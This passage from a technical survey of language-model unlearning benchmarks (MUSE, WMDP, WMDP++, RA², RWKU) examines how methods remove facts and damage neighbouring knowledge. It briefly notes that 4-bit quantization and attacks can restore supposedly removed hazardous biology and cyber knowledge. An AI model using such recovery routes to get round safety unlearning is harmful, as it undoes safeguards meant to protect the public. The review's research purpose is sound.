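Better evidence comes from the new questions they generated for News. The full set had 126,224 questions, and removing those about shared facts left 69,609. After gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, the model gave the whole reference answer to 13,298 questions in the full set and 3,702 in the reduced set, or about 17 percent of the questions about shared facts and 5 percent of the others. Shared facts raise the score on forget questions, so a method that preserves them can look as if it failed to forget.

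However, overlap with the wiki does not noticeably raise the retrained model's score on Books. The forget and retain sets share facts about as often in News, where the retrained model scores slightly higher. Testing the original models before any fine-tuning would help distinguish the explanations, because their scores would reflect guesswork and background knowledge but nothing learned from the retain set. Lee and colleagues do not report these scores.

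A score of zero on the forget questions means the method removed too much. MUSE nevertheless treats lower scores as better and counts any score below the retrained model's as a success. NPO's zero on Books therefore counts as a success, though it probably reflects the same damage that cut the model's utility to 22.8.

Jiang and colleagues rebuilt only the forget questions and left the retain questions for future work. Other benchmarks label shared facts, but papers published as late as November 2026 still use MUSE's original retain sets.

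### Losing the wording and keeping the facts

Books represents a copyright request in which the model should stop reproducing the novels but still be able to discuss their world. MUSE also expects the model to lose facts from the novels, not just their wording. The model should be able to answer questions based on the wiki but not questions based on the novels, even though the same fact may answer both. The retrained model resolves this conflict in principle, because it has whatever facts it learned from the wiki. An unlearning method has no list of those facts and must infer them from the retain text.

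The assessment of Who's Harry Potter, one of the 2024 methods, depends heavily on this choice. The method adjusts the target model's predictions by subtracting the changes that further training on the novels would cause. On Books, it cut the wording score from 99.8 to 18.0, near the retrained model's 14.3, and kept utility at 63.6, but the model still scored 55.7 on questions about the novels. This would be close to a success if the request were only to stop copying, but it fails MUSE's criteria because the model retains too much knowledge of the plot.

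Shkabrii and colleagues found a similar gap on News. When they measured forgetting by wording, their method, PINT, matched the retrained model while preserving 91 percent of the target model's utility. Gradient ascent preserved 83 percent and RMU 68 percent. When they measured forgetting by questions about the articles, every method they tried reduced utility by at least a third before matching the retrained model. The retrained model kept almost all of the target model's utility, so forgetting the articles and preserving utility are compatible on this corpus. The methods fail to separate facts in the forgotten articles from facts in the retained ones.

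### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later papers report much higher utility on Books than the 2024 experiments did. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) replaces gradual training with a direct calculation of the change to selected weights. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) tests the older methods with retain-loss weights from 0.1 to 300. The first three rows below come from Batorski and colleagues and the last two from Abitante and colleagues.

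| Method | News: forget questions | News: utility | Books: forget questions | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 56.9 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 44.8 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| GROM | 24.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 65.6 |
| Gradient ascent, tuned ordinary retain loss | 57.0 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 68.7 |
| NPO, tuned ordinary retain loss | 52.1 | 48.9 | 33.4 | 60.1 |

On Books, gradient ascent with the same kind of retain loss kept a utility of only 10.7 in 2024. With a tuned weight it reached 68.7, almost equal to its target model's 69.6, while the wording score fell to zero. The comparison is imperfect because that target model answered fewer questions about the novels even before unlearning, scoring 47.1 rather than 59.4. Still, much of the damage reported in 2024 seems to have come from the settings rather than from the wiki's similarity to the novels.

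Part of the improvement also comes from forgetting less. On Books, methods that bring the forget score close to zero tend to have a utility of about 48, as SimNPO does. *SAUL* (2026) reports 48.3 with a forget score of 0.8. Methods with forget scores near the retrained model's keep more utility. *RA²* scored 26.3 on the forget questions and 56.6 on utility, or 85 percent of the target model's utility. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports a utility of 60.0 for a method based on reinforcement learning, against 22.1 for NPO. The paper uses a version of ROUGE that does not penalize extra words, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

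There has been less progress on News, where the tuned methods preserve about 90 percent of utility but remove few of the facts in the forgotten articles. Gradient ascent barely reduced how much of the articles' wording the model reproduced, with a score of 52.2 compared with 56.9 before unlearning. GROM forgot more than the retrained model and lost half its utility.

Among models that forget about as much as the retrained model, the scores suggest that Books is not harder than News. At that level of forgetting, *RA²* kept 85 percent of utility on Books, while none of the methods that Shkabrii and colleagues tested on News kept more than two thirds. But researchers often describe Books as the harder corpus. Batorski and colleagues cite the entanglement between the novels and the wiki, and *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*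 (2025) cites the longer sequences and richer semantics of Books.

The random split is one plausible reason. Articles from the same publisher share a style, a format and much of their vocabulary, so a method has little to distinguish the forget articles from the retain articles. GROM suppresses words that are distinctive of the forget text and spares words common in the retain text. When Batorski and colleagues removed that distinction, the method's combined score for forgetting and utility fell by 13 points on News and 4 on Books. *SEPS* (2025) put forget and retain questions in the same prompt and found that none of the tested methods could distinguish them on News. MUSE puts only one question in each prompt and does not test for this.

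A model's utility score can fall even when the model still holds the knowledge being tested. Models often run with their weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Unlearning tends to change each weight only slightly, and Abitante and colleagues explain that rounding can return many weights to the values they would have had without unlearning. When Batorski and colleagues rounded the SimNPO model for Books, its score on forget questions rose from 0 to 34.0 and its utility from 48.3 to 52.4. Rounding the target model instead lowered its utility from 67.0 to 50.6. SimNPO had therefore suppressed at least some of the wiki knowledge it seemed to have destroyed, as it had with knowledge of the novels.

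## WMDP: academic subjects close to hazardous knowledge

TOFU and MUSE train a model on a known body of text and then test methods for removing part of it. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, targets knowledge from a model's original training that could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Nobody can list all the texts this knowledge came from, so WMDP has no model retrained without them to compare against, and its retain set is in principle everything harmless that the model knows. Researchers usually test whether a model has kept that harmless knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects. A few of those subjects are close to the hazardous material, but most are unrelated to it.

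### A forget set that stands in for something worse

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a total cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

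A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so WMDP's questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, borders on them or is a component of them. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels.

| Level | Biology | Computing | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | General biology | General computer security | The model keeps as much as possible |
| Precursor | Expert-level virology | Vulnerability research | Unlearning removes it, and WMDP tests for it |
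| Hazardous | Bioweapons | Attacks on critical infrastructure | It goes when the precursors go |

The public version of WMDP omits 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. The open chat model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the withheld ones.

The scheme works only if forgetting spreads from the middle level to the bottom one and stops before it reaches the top level, even though there is no clear line between expert and undergraduate virology. Li and colleagues doubted that unlearning chemistry would improve safety enough to justify the loss of general ability, so they use the chemistry questions only to measure hazardous knowledge and apply unlearning to biology and cybersecurity.

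Unlearning methods train on forget texts supplied by Li and colleagues, not on the test questions. The biology texts are the research papers behind the questions, and the cybersecurity texts are passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model rated as detailed material on hacking. The cybersecurity texts match their test poorly. Hu and Rostami searched the forget texts for a keyword from each correct answer and found one for 93 percent of the biology questions but only 46 percent of the cybersecurity questions. They read five of the cybersecurity matches and found that only one reflected knowledge shared by the text and the question. They estimated that the forget texts contain the knowledge needed for 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity test.

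This estimate is rough because it rests on only five cases. Still, if most of the cybersecurity questions depend on knowledge or skills from outside the forget texts, a method that lowers the score to chance has removed much more than what those texts contain. Some of the questions require the model to work through a program, a skill that ordinary programmers need, and damage to that skill would lower the WMDP score and count as successful forgetting.

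### RMU and the retain texts it left unused

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) along with the benchmark. The retain losses used with gradient ascent and NPO act on the model's predictions, while RMU acts on its activations, the numbers that represent each token inside the network. Let $h_w(t)$ be the activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer of a model with weights $w$, and let $h_{\text{target}}(t)$ be the activations of the target model at the same layer. For a forget text $x_f$, the forget loss is

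$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac{1}{|x_f|}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert h_w(t)-c\,u\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a random direction, chosen once and then fixed, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. Minimizing this loss moves every token of a hazardous text toward the same long and meaningless vector, which later layers struggle to process. For a retain text $x_r$, the retain loss is

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\frac{1}{|x_r|}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert h_w(t)-h_{\text{target}}(t)\rVert^2$$

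The retain loss is zero when the model represents harmless text exactly as it did before unlearning. RMU averages both losses over many texts and minimizes $L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used the seventh layer, $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$. They changed weights only in that layer and the two below it.

The first release of the paper described an earlier method, CUT, which steered activations toward those of a novice. Further tests showed that the size of the activations mattered but the novice direction did not, so RMU uses a random direction. Scores from the first release are for CUT, so they can't be combined with those below.

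Li and colleagues built two retain sets for training. One samples general biology papers, excluding the forget papers and any that match keywords from the biosecurity questions. The other contains GitHub text on subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development. They published both sets for others to try but trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because RMU worked better when the retain text differed clearly from the forget text. Similar text made the model relearn what it had lost, presumably by pushing shared weights back toward their old values.

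WikiText provides examples of ordinary prose but doesn't systematically cover the biology and computing that the model should keep, so RMU has little information about where to stop removing knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and blame it for RMU's lack of precision.

The unused sets might not have helped much with the subjects most at risk, though. The keyword filter probably removed a lot of harmless virology, and none of the search terms for the computing set were about security. The sets mostly cover general biology and computing, which RMU disturbs little anyway. When Li and colleagues tracked activations while training a larger model, Yi-34B, those for both unused sets stayed about the same size as in the target model.

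*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a later method that uses the published retain sets, but not to train the model, because it redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The method cut Zephyr-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.9 to 58.1 percent. The overall MMLU score could stay this stable even if the model did much worse in computer security.

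### How far two subjects can move the MMLU average

Besides the overall MMLU score, Li and colleagues report scores on four subjects near the forget set, which serve as a neighbor set for testing: college biology and virology for biosecurity, and college computer science and computer security for cybersecurity. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
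|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

After RMU, both models did no better than guessing on virology. In computer security, Zephyr-7B lost half of its advantage over guessing and Yi-34B lost almost two thirds. The accuracy of a third model, Mixtral-8x7B, fell less, from 50.0 to 34.3 percent in virology and from 80.0 to 58.0 percent in computer security. All three models lost much less accuracy in the broader college subjects.

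These losses hardly change the overall MMLU score because the two subjects make up so little of the exam. The documentation of EvalScope, a software package for testing models, lists 14,042 test questions, of which 166 are on virology and 100 on computer security. Li and colleagues scored the exam with another package, lm-evaluation-harness. According to its current guide, *Groups and Benchmarks*, it pools all the questions, so a subject with more questions has more weight.

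Zephyr-7B's virology scores correspond to 87 correct answers before unlearning and 43 after. In computer security, it went from 65 correct answers to 45. Together, these losses lower the MMLU average by

$$\frac{44+20}{14{,}042}=0.46\text{ percentage points}$$

If all 57 subjects counted equally, the average would fall by $(26.5+20.0)/57=0.82$ points. Even if both subjects had dropped all the way to guessing, the pooled average would have fallen by only about 0.6. *RA²* reports ten RMU runs that differed only in their random seed, and their MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 points. Removing the model's knowledge of virology and half its knowledge of computer security therefore lowers the pooled average by less than two standard deviations of the variation between runs.

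The one-point drop that Li and colleagues report amounts to about 140 fewer correct answers. Virology and computer security account for nearly half of that net loss, although they contain under 2 percent of the questions. The damage in these two subjects is severe, but a reader who sees only the total would probably assume slight damage across all subjects.

Ranking methods by MMLU can also give the opposite result from ranking them by the near subjects. SCRUB, an older method that Li and colleagues adapted from image classification, left Zephyr-7B with 51.2 percent on MMLU, about six points below RMU. But it kept virology at 40.3 percent and computer security at 62.0, both far above RMU's scores. SCRUB also removed less of the hazardous knowledge than RMU did, leaving WMDP biology at 43.8 percent and cybersecurity at 39.3, so these results don't show that it is the better method.

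*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it analyzed. Such errors make the size of the fall from 52.4 to 25.9 hard to interpret, though they cannot explain the fall itself, since Zephyr-7B answered the same questions before and after unlearning. Where the answer key is wrong, a model that knew the right answer got no credit for it before unlearning, so losing that knowledge does not lower its score. The true loss may therefore be larger than 26.5 points.

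Researchers still rely on the pooled score. *ICCU* (2026), for instance, uses all 57 subjects together to detect collateral damage.

### Whether lost virology counts as damage

The 44 lost virology answers count as damage only if the model was meant to keep them. Li and colleagues think it was, describing the lost material as introductory virology and concluding that RMU removes too much. But "dual-use virology" is also one of WMDP's categories, with 228 questions, and the benchmark does not specify where introductory virology ends.

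Some of the reasoning in the WMDP paper could support a wider forget set. WMDP includes research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. The paper acknowledges the value of this research for gene therapy, but argues that the general public would gain little from wide access to it and that it could do harm. Someone could similarly argue that basic virology helps a beginner follow the advanced material, and that losing it is acceptable for the sake of safety.

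The argument is weaker for introductory virology than for viral vectors, because many more people have an ordinary use for the basics, including students, nurses and anyone reading about a vaccine. Textbooks also cover them, so removing them from a model does little to hinder an attacker. On balance, it seems right to count their loss as damage, though the case is less clear than for college biology.

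Li and colleagues note that most computer security knowledge serves both attack and defense, so removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They see more room for selective removal in biology, where some knowledge, such as the history of weapons programs, has little defensive use. They suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original. The harm from removing virology knowledge then depends on how many of the people who need it fail to qualify for access.

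Retraining a model without the dangerous papers could answer part of the question by showing how much introductory virology it still learns. The Deep Ignorance project did something close to this for biology, training one model on data filtered to remove dual-use biology and a matching model on unfiltered data. *RA²* compared several unlearned models with this pair on 3,000 general questions, but it looked at the overall pattern of answers, not at virology.

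Whichever view is right, pooling virology with 56 other subjects is a poor way to score it. If the model should forget virology, those questions should be removed from the utility score, which now counts successful forgetting as a loss. If the model should keep it, a drop to chance accuracy is a serious failure and should be scored separately.

### Forgetting law and losing jurisprudence

Li and colleagues provide a second test that avoids the hazardous material and most of this ambiguity. The model must forget a few MMLU subjects that they considered relatively separate from the rest of the exam, and all the other subjects serve as the retain set for testing. The forget texts come from openly licensed textbooks, from high school to graduate level. Li and colleagues also report results for closely related subjects that the model should keep. The table shows Zephyr-7B's results before and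 after RMU.

| Subjects to forget | Forget score | Related subjects to keep | Related score | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International and professional law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| High school macro- and microeconomics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |
| High school, conceptual and college physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | High school and college mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |

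Forgetting law removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing in jurisprudence, the theory of law. There is no safety reason to remove knowledge of jurisprudence, so RMU can damage close subjects even when they are not suspect themselves. However, a general law textbook may well teach some jurisprudence, in which case the forget set included part of what the model was supposed to keep.

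Before unlearning, the target model scored less than 10 points above guessing in mathematics, and it lost more than half of that margin. Li and colleagues describe the change as small, which is true in points, but a model that is already weak in a subject can lose only a few points before it is guessing.

The MMLU column includes the subjects that the model was meant to forget, so part of the fall from 58.6 to 54.5 reflects successful unlearning, especially since professional law is the largest subject in the exam. Jurisprudence fell from 77 correct answers out of 108 to 40, which accounts for only 0.26 of the 4.1 points.

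The same arithmetic for economics shows losses beyond the forgotten subjects and econometrics, the subject chosen as their neighbor. The overall fall of 3.6 points represents about 505 answers. The two forgotten subjects have 628 questions in total, so a loss of 32.9 points there accounts for roughly 207 of those answers. Econometrics accounts for about five. Nearly 300 more lost answers must be in subjects that the test did not choose as close to economics, and the published table does not identify them. Econometrics is largely statistics, so a subject that shares more vocabulary with the textbooks could easily have suffered more.

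This smaller test is still used. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports its main results on physics, law and economics and puts its results on the hazardous subjects in an appendix.

### WMDP++: harmless questions at the same level

College biology may be too broad to detect damage near the forget set, and MMLU's virology questions are unreliable. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) wrote questions to fill the gap between these two subjects. Their benchmark, WMDP++, adds 100 harmless "boundary" questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, all for testing only. A second part of the benchmark tests whether attackers can recover the forgotten knowledge.

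Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions in each field into 25 categories, then write four new ones per category. It was meant to match the technical depth and style of the originals but keep to topics such as mechanisms, evolutionary history and the detection of attacks. A human expert and three language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, checked the cybersecurity questions for accuracy, difficulty and safety. Only the language models checked the biology questions, because specialists would have needed too much time.

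The results confirm that MMLU can miss severe damage. Diamant and colleagues tested the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released after applying RMU. Its overall MMLU score was 57.6 percent, compared with 58.7 for the original model. Its score on MMLU's high school and college biology questions fell from 72.0 to 69.2. On the boundary questions, its score fell from 98 to 47 in biology and from 96 to 46 in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues had already reported the losses in virology and computer security, so the criticism applies more to the later habit of quoting only the overall MMLU score than to their paper.

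The damage sometimes shows in the MMLU score too. When Diamant and colleagues used RMU to remove biology knowledge from another model, Llama-3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 60.1 to 40.2. For every method they tuned themselves, they chose settings using the WMDP and MMLU scores, so the selection did not favor settings that preserved knowledge close to the hazardous material.

The scores also allow a comparison that the paper does not make, between the harm to hazardous knowledge and the harm to its harmless surroundings. The share of a model's advantage over guessing that unlearning removes is

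$$\frac{\text{score before}-\text{score after}}{\text{score before}-25}$$

The table gives this share, in percent, for Zephyr-7B. ELM trains a model to answer as a novice in the subject would. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that conflicts with a small retain set.

| Method | WMDP biology | Boundary biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Boundary cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
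| RMU | 84 | 70 | 68 | 70 |
| OrthoGrad | 86 | 85 | 100 | 93 |
| ELM | 96 | 96 | 74 | 86 |
| NPO | 99 | 99 | 55 | 56 |
| SimNPO | 50 | 42 | 46 | 48 |

In almost every case, the method removed about as much harmless knowledge as hazardous knowledge. SimNPO seems to do less damage only because it also removed less hazardous knowledge. RMU in biology had the largest gap in favor of removing hazardous knowledge, but even that gap was modest. With 100 questions per field, each boundary figure could be off by several points in either direction, so small differences between methods mean little, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

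The boundary questions may not measure exactly what they are supposed to. GPT-5.2 was instructed to write them at the level of a doctoral specialist, yet Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023, answered 98 percent of the biology ones correctly before unlearning. It answered only 72 percent of high school and college biology questions correctly. The most likely explanation is that the right option often stands out from the wrong ones, so a model can find it through careful reading and a general sense of the subject. If so, the model may have fallen to 47 percent because it could no longer read normally when a question used the vocabulary of the forgotten subject, not because it forgot half of the facts.

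Another experiment in the paper supports this for ELM. Diamant and colleagues placed solved boundary questions before the one the model had to answer. The ELM model's biology score rose from 28 to 93 percent, so it still had nearly all of the ability it seemed to have lost. The RMU model's score fell from 47 to 25 percent. With RMU, more text about the subject seems to make the disruption worse, even when every question in the prompt is harmless.

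### RA²: harmless questions in hazardous company

*RA²* directly examines this sensitivity to the surrounding text. It uses the term "forget-adjacent utility" for the ability to answer a harmless question when material related to the forget set appears nearby. Its three tests all start from ordinary MMLU questions and leave the correct answer unchanged.

- **MMLU Perturbed** replaces one of the wrong options with a term from the forgotten field. In the paper's example, a medical question about scar tissue has the name of a virus among its choices.
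- **WMDP→MMLU** puts a solved WMDP question before an MMLU question on any subject and scores only the second.
- **Bio-MNCP** asks each question twice, once under the label "general biology" and once under the label "biosecurity risk". The question itself may be about accounting.

Bio-MNCP yields two numbers. The first is accuracy under the "biosecurity risk" label. The second, the cue gap, shows how much more the alarming label disturbs the model than the neutral one does:

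$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[D(q_i^-)-D(q_i^+)\big]$$

Here $q_i^-$ and $q_i^+$ are question $i$ under the alarming and neutral labels. $D(q)$ is the distance between the unlearned and target models' scores for the four answer options, after subtracting each model's average score. A positive gap means that the word "biosecurity" alone moves the unlearned model further from its original behavior.

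WMDP++ tests knowledge close to the forget set, while the tests in *RA²* use questions on any subject and put the hazardous subject elsewhere in the prompt. A failure on the *RA²* tests therefore cannot be due to missing facts about viruses. In one of the paper's examples, Zephyr-7B after RMU could still name chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but it produced gibberish when the question was preceded by a note that the prompt came from a biosecurity review.

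The proposed remedy changes where RMU sends the activations of forget texts. RMU moves them toward a random vector that may be unlike anything the later layers have ever processed. RA² moves them toward activations that harmless text produces. It first runs the model on WikiText and picks 5,000 widely spaced activations as anchors, then updates these as training goes on. For each token of a forget text, it finds the three nearest anchors $r_1,r_2,r_3$ and minimizes

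$$L_{\text{attract}}=\frac{1}{|x_f|}\sum_{t\in x_f}\sum_{j=1}^{3}a_j(t)\big(1-\cos(h_w(t),r_j)\big)$$

The weights $a_j(t)$ sum to 1 and favor the closest anchor. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the loss falls as the token's activations line up with those of ordinary text. A retain loss like RMU's, applied one layer higher, keeps the model's processing of WikiText unchanged.

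The table shows averages over ten runs on Zephyr-7B. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU to make the forgetting harder to undo. The WMDP column is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

| Model | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU Perturbed | WMDP→MMLU | Bio-MNCP accuracy | Cue gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 53.9 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 27.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 | 1.44 |
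| RMU-LAT | 29.7 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 | 2.54 |
| RA² | 29.5 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 | 0.60 |

RMU-LAT has the best MMLU score of the three methods and the worst score on every adjacent test. After one WMDP question, it did no better than guessing on the next question, whatever the subject. RA² did much better but still lost over 40 percent of the target model's advantage over guessing. Bio-MNCP provides the weakest evidence of the three tests. Its scores from single runs mostly move in steps of 1.6 points, which suggests it has only 64 questions, so RA²'s apparent gain over the target model is about two more correct answers.

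Pushing activations away from the anchors instead of toward them gives the clearest sign that ordinary MMLU cannot detect this kind of damage. This produced about as much forgetting and left MMLU at 57.1, but the score on WMDP→MMLU dropped to 24.0.

RA²'s lead over RMU is less secure than it looks in the table, because RMU also forgot slightly more. In the paper's run with a stronger push to forget, RA²'s WMDP average fell from 30.6 to 28.1, close to RMU's 27.6, but its WMDP→MMLU score also fell, from 44.6 to 32.6, only about three points above RMU's. Its MMLU Perturbed score was 54.7, about two points above RMU's. RA²'s advantage over RMU on these two tests may therefore be small at equal levels of forgetting, though it is large over RMU-LAT, which forgot about as much as RA² in the main comparison.

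In a separate comparison, plain NPO scored 45.3 on WMDP→MMLU, higher than RA², with a WMDP average of 29.9, but its MMLU score fell to 54.2. Adding RA²'s anchors and retain loss to NPO raised WMDP→MMLU to 49.1 and MMLU to 57.3 without reducing forgetting. This combination has the best WMDP→MMLU score in the paper among methods that forgot a comparable amount.

On a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the difference is visible even without tests of adjacent subjects. RMU lowered the MMLU score from 72.9 to 57.3, while RA² lowered it to 66.6 and removed slightly more biology knowledge.

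RA² trains on WikiText, as RMU does, so it gets no systematic examples of the virology or computer security that RMU erased. Its anchors help the model keep functioning when a prompt mentions those fields, which is different from remembering them. The adjacent tests use MMLU as a whole, so they don't show whether RA² preserves introductory virology. Testing RA² on the boundary questions of WMDP++ would check this more directly.

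## Tests on real people: linked people, shared topics and similar questions

WMDP doesn't specify the boundary between dangerous and introductory virology. A named person looks like a clearer target for unlearning, which is one reason *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses real people. But facts about a real person are often also facts about relatives, colleagues, cities and books, while TOFU's invented authors have few such ties. Tests on real people therefore need a rule for choosing which connections to check.

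### Neighbors from Wikipedia links

To build the RWKU benchmark, Jin and colleagues chose the 200 people with the most Wikipedia page views from a ranking of famous people. RWKU supplies only a person's name and the original model for unlearning, and its retain set is only for testing. Because it has no forget texts, Jin and colleagues prompted the model to write about each person and used that text as the forget set.

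To find neighbors, they followed the hyperlinks on the person's Wikipedia page and used popularity and GPT-4 to filter the linked pages. They kept only questions that Llama 3 8B could already answer, which left 11,379 neighbor questions, or about 57 per person. In their example, a model that forgets Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. A one-way link is enough and a neighbor doesn't have to be a person, so Florence could count as a neighbor of the historian Benedetto Varchi.

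The neighbor questions reveal damage that a general exam misses. When Jin and colleagues used NPO on Llama 3, the average neighbor score fell from 90.7 to 72.6, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 65.7 to 64.8 percent.

*Opt-Out* also takes its 20 targets from popular Wikipedia pages, but it has a narrower link rule, which requires the target's page and the neighbor's page to link to each other. Of the people who meet this rule, the ten with the most page views over three years become the target's neighbors. Some people are neighbors of several targets, so there are 144 different neighbors rather than 200.

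GPT-4o turned the pages into 15,651 forget questions and 90,954 retain questions. *Opt-Out* uses 80 percent of the retain questions for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. The test questions are new, but they are about the same 144 people as the training questions. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would answer questions about a neighbor who is not among them.

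Without retain data in training, NPO reduced *Opt-Out*'s combined retain score from 51.2 to zero and MMLU accuracy from 68.1 to 36.3 percent. With a retain loss, the figures were 46.6 and 62.5. *Opt-Out* concludes that training on neighbors is critical. But its training data also included 50,000 general instruction examples, and the retain score covers both kinds of data, so this comparison can't show how much the neighbors contributed.

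Both benchmarks favor famous people because unlearning can only be tested on facts the model has learned. Bushipaka and colleagues object that realistic requests come from people with a moderate online presence. They also found that the targets their model had memorized most thoroughly were the hardest to unlearn. If the same is true of retained facts, unlearning would damage facts about famous neighbors least, and these tests would understate the damage to facts about a target's lesser-known relatives and colleagues.

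Later researchers do not always keep a benchmark's original neighbors. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns the first ten people on RWKU's list together and uses passages about the next ten for the retain loss. Its neighbor questions are also about the second ten, who are famous but need not have any link to the targets. "Neighbor" therefore does not mean what it did in RWKU, and the test covers people the model has just trained on.

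### Which neighbors lose most

Chang and Lee compared neighbors chosen by link, by profession and by question form. They selected ten prominent people and had GPT-4o write questions about them from Wikipedia. The forget set consisted of 150 of these questions. The examples below are for J. K. Rowling.

| Neighbor set | How they chose it | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked people | Wikipedia pages link both ways | What was Emma Watson's first lead role? | 182 |
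| Same profession | Other people in the target's field | On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot? | 150 |
| Similar questions | Same wording once names and dates are masked | When was Nelson Mandela born? | 212 |

To build the third set, Chang and Lee measured the similarity of the masked forget questions and grouped those that scored at least 0.75 with one another. They discarded groups with fewer than three questions. GPT-4o then filled the remaining patterns with names that appeared in none of the other sets. Questions about linked people or people in the same profession had to score 0.4 or less against the forget questions, so only the third set shared the form of the forget questions. For every set, Chang and Lee kept only questions the model answered correctly before unlearning.

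They applied four methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at first without a retain loss. Two were gradient ascent and NPO. The others were refusal fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer "I don't know", and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer such a refusal to the true answer. They adjusted the training so that the model forgot roughly the same amount with each method.

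Their utility score averages four measures: word overlap with the correct answer, the probability of that answer, whether the model's reply follows logically from it, and how closely the reply matches the one the model gave before unlearning. The table shows the percentage of utility each set lost, calculated from their published scores.

| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Similar questions |
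|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |

Performance fell most on similar questions under every method. It also fell most on them in all eight runs of a further test that varied the learning rate and training length, by 3 to 15 points more than on the next-worst set. Links and professions made little difference except under DPO. The choice of method affected the loss more than the choice of neighbor did. But performance fell by at least 42 percent on every set, so the experiment compares degrees of severe damage.

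Chang and Lee report the same ordering on TOFU, but their table of scores shows the reverse for three of the four methods. Under DPO, for instance, scores fell 55 percent on other invented authors and 42 percent on similar questions, while under NPO they fell 61 percent on both. The labels on the two columns may be swapped. Each set also had only 34 questions, so the TOFU results add little support either way.

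Chang and Lee then divided the similar questions by subject. The targets were people, so if closeness of subject determined the damage, scores should have fallen most on questions about people. Under gradient ascent, those scores fell 51 percent, while scores on questions about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products fell 79 to 84 percent. However, the table lists identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO in all four non-human categories, probably because of a copying error, so the results are weaker evidence against subject matter as the main cause than they appear.

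They also report that performance fell more on questions that matched the forget set in both form and profession, or in both form and links, than on questions that matched in only one respect. Subject matter therefore seems to add to the damage when questions have a similar form, which is hard to reconcile with the heavier losses for companies and products.

### Lost facts or a lost way of answering

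A model that wrongly answers "When was Nelson Mandela born?" may have lost the date or learned to avoid correctly answering questions in that form. To separate these possibilities, Chang and Lee had GPT-4o reword the similar and dissimilar questions, with three versions of each. Performance still fell more on the similar questions, and the researchers concluded that surface wording alone does not explain the effect.

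The scores behind that conclusion support it only weakly.

| Reworded questions | Dissimilar set | Similar set |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.313 | 0.310 |
| After NPO | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| After refusal fine-tuning | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| After DPO | 0.127 | 0.122 |

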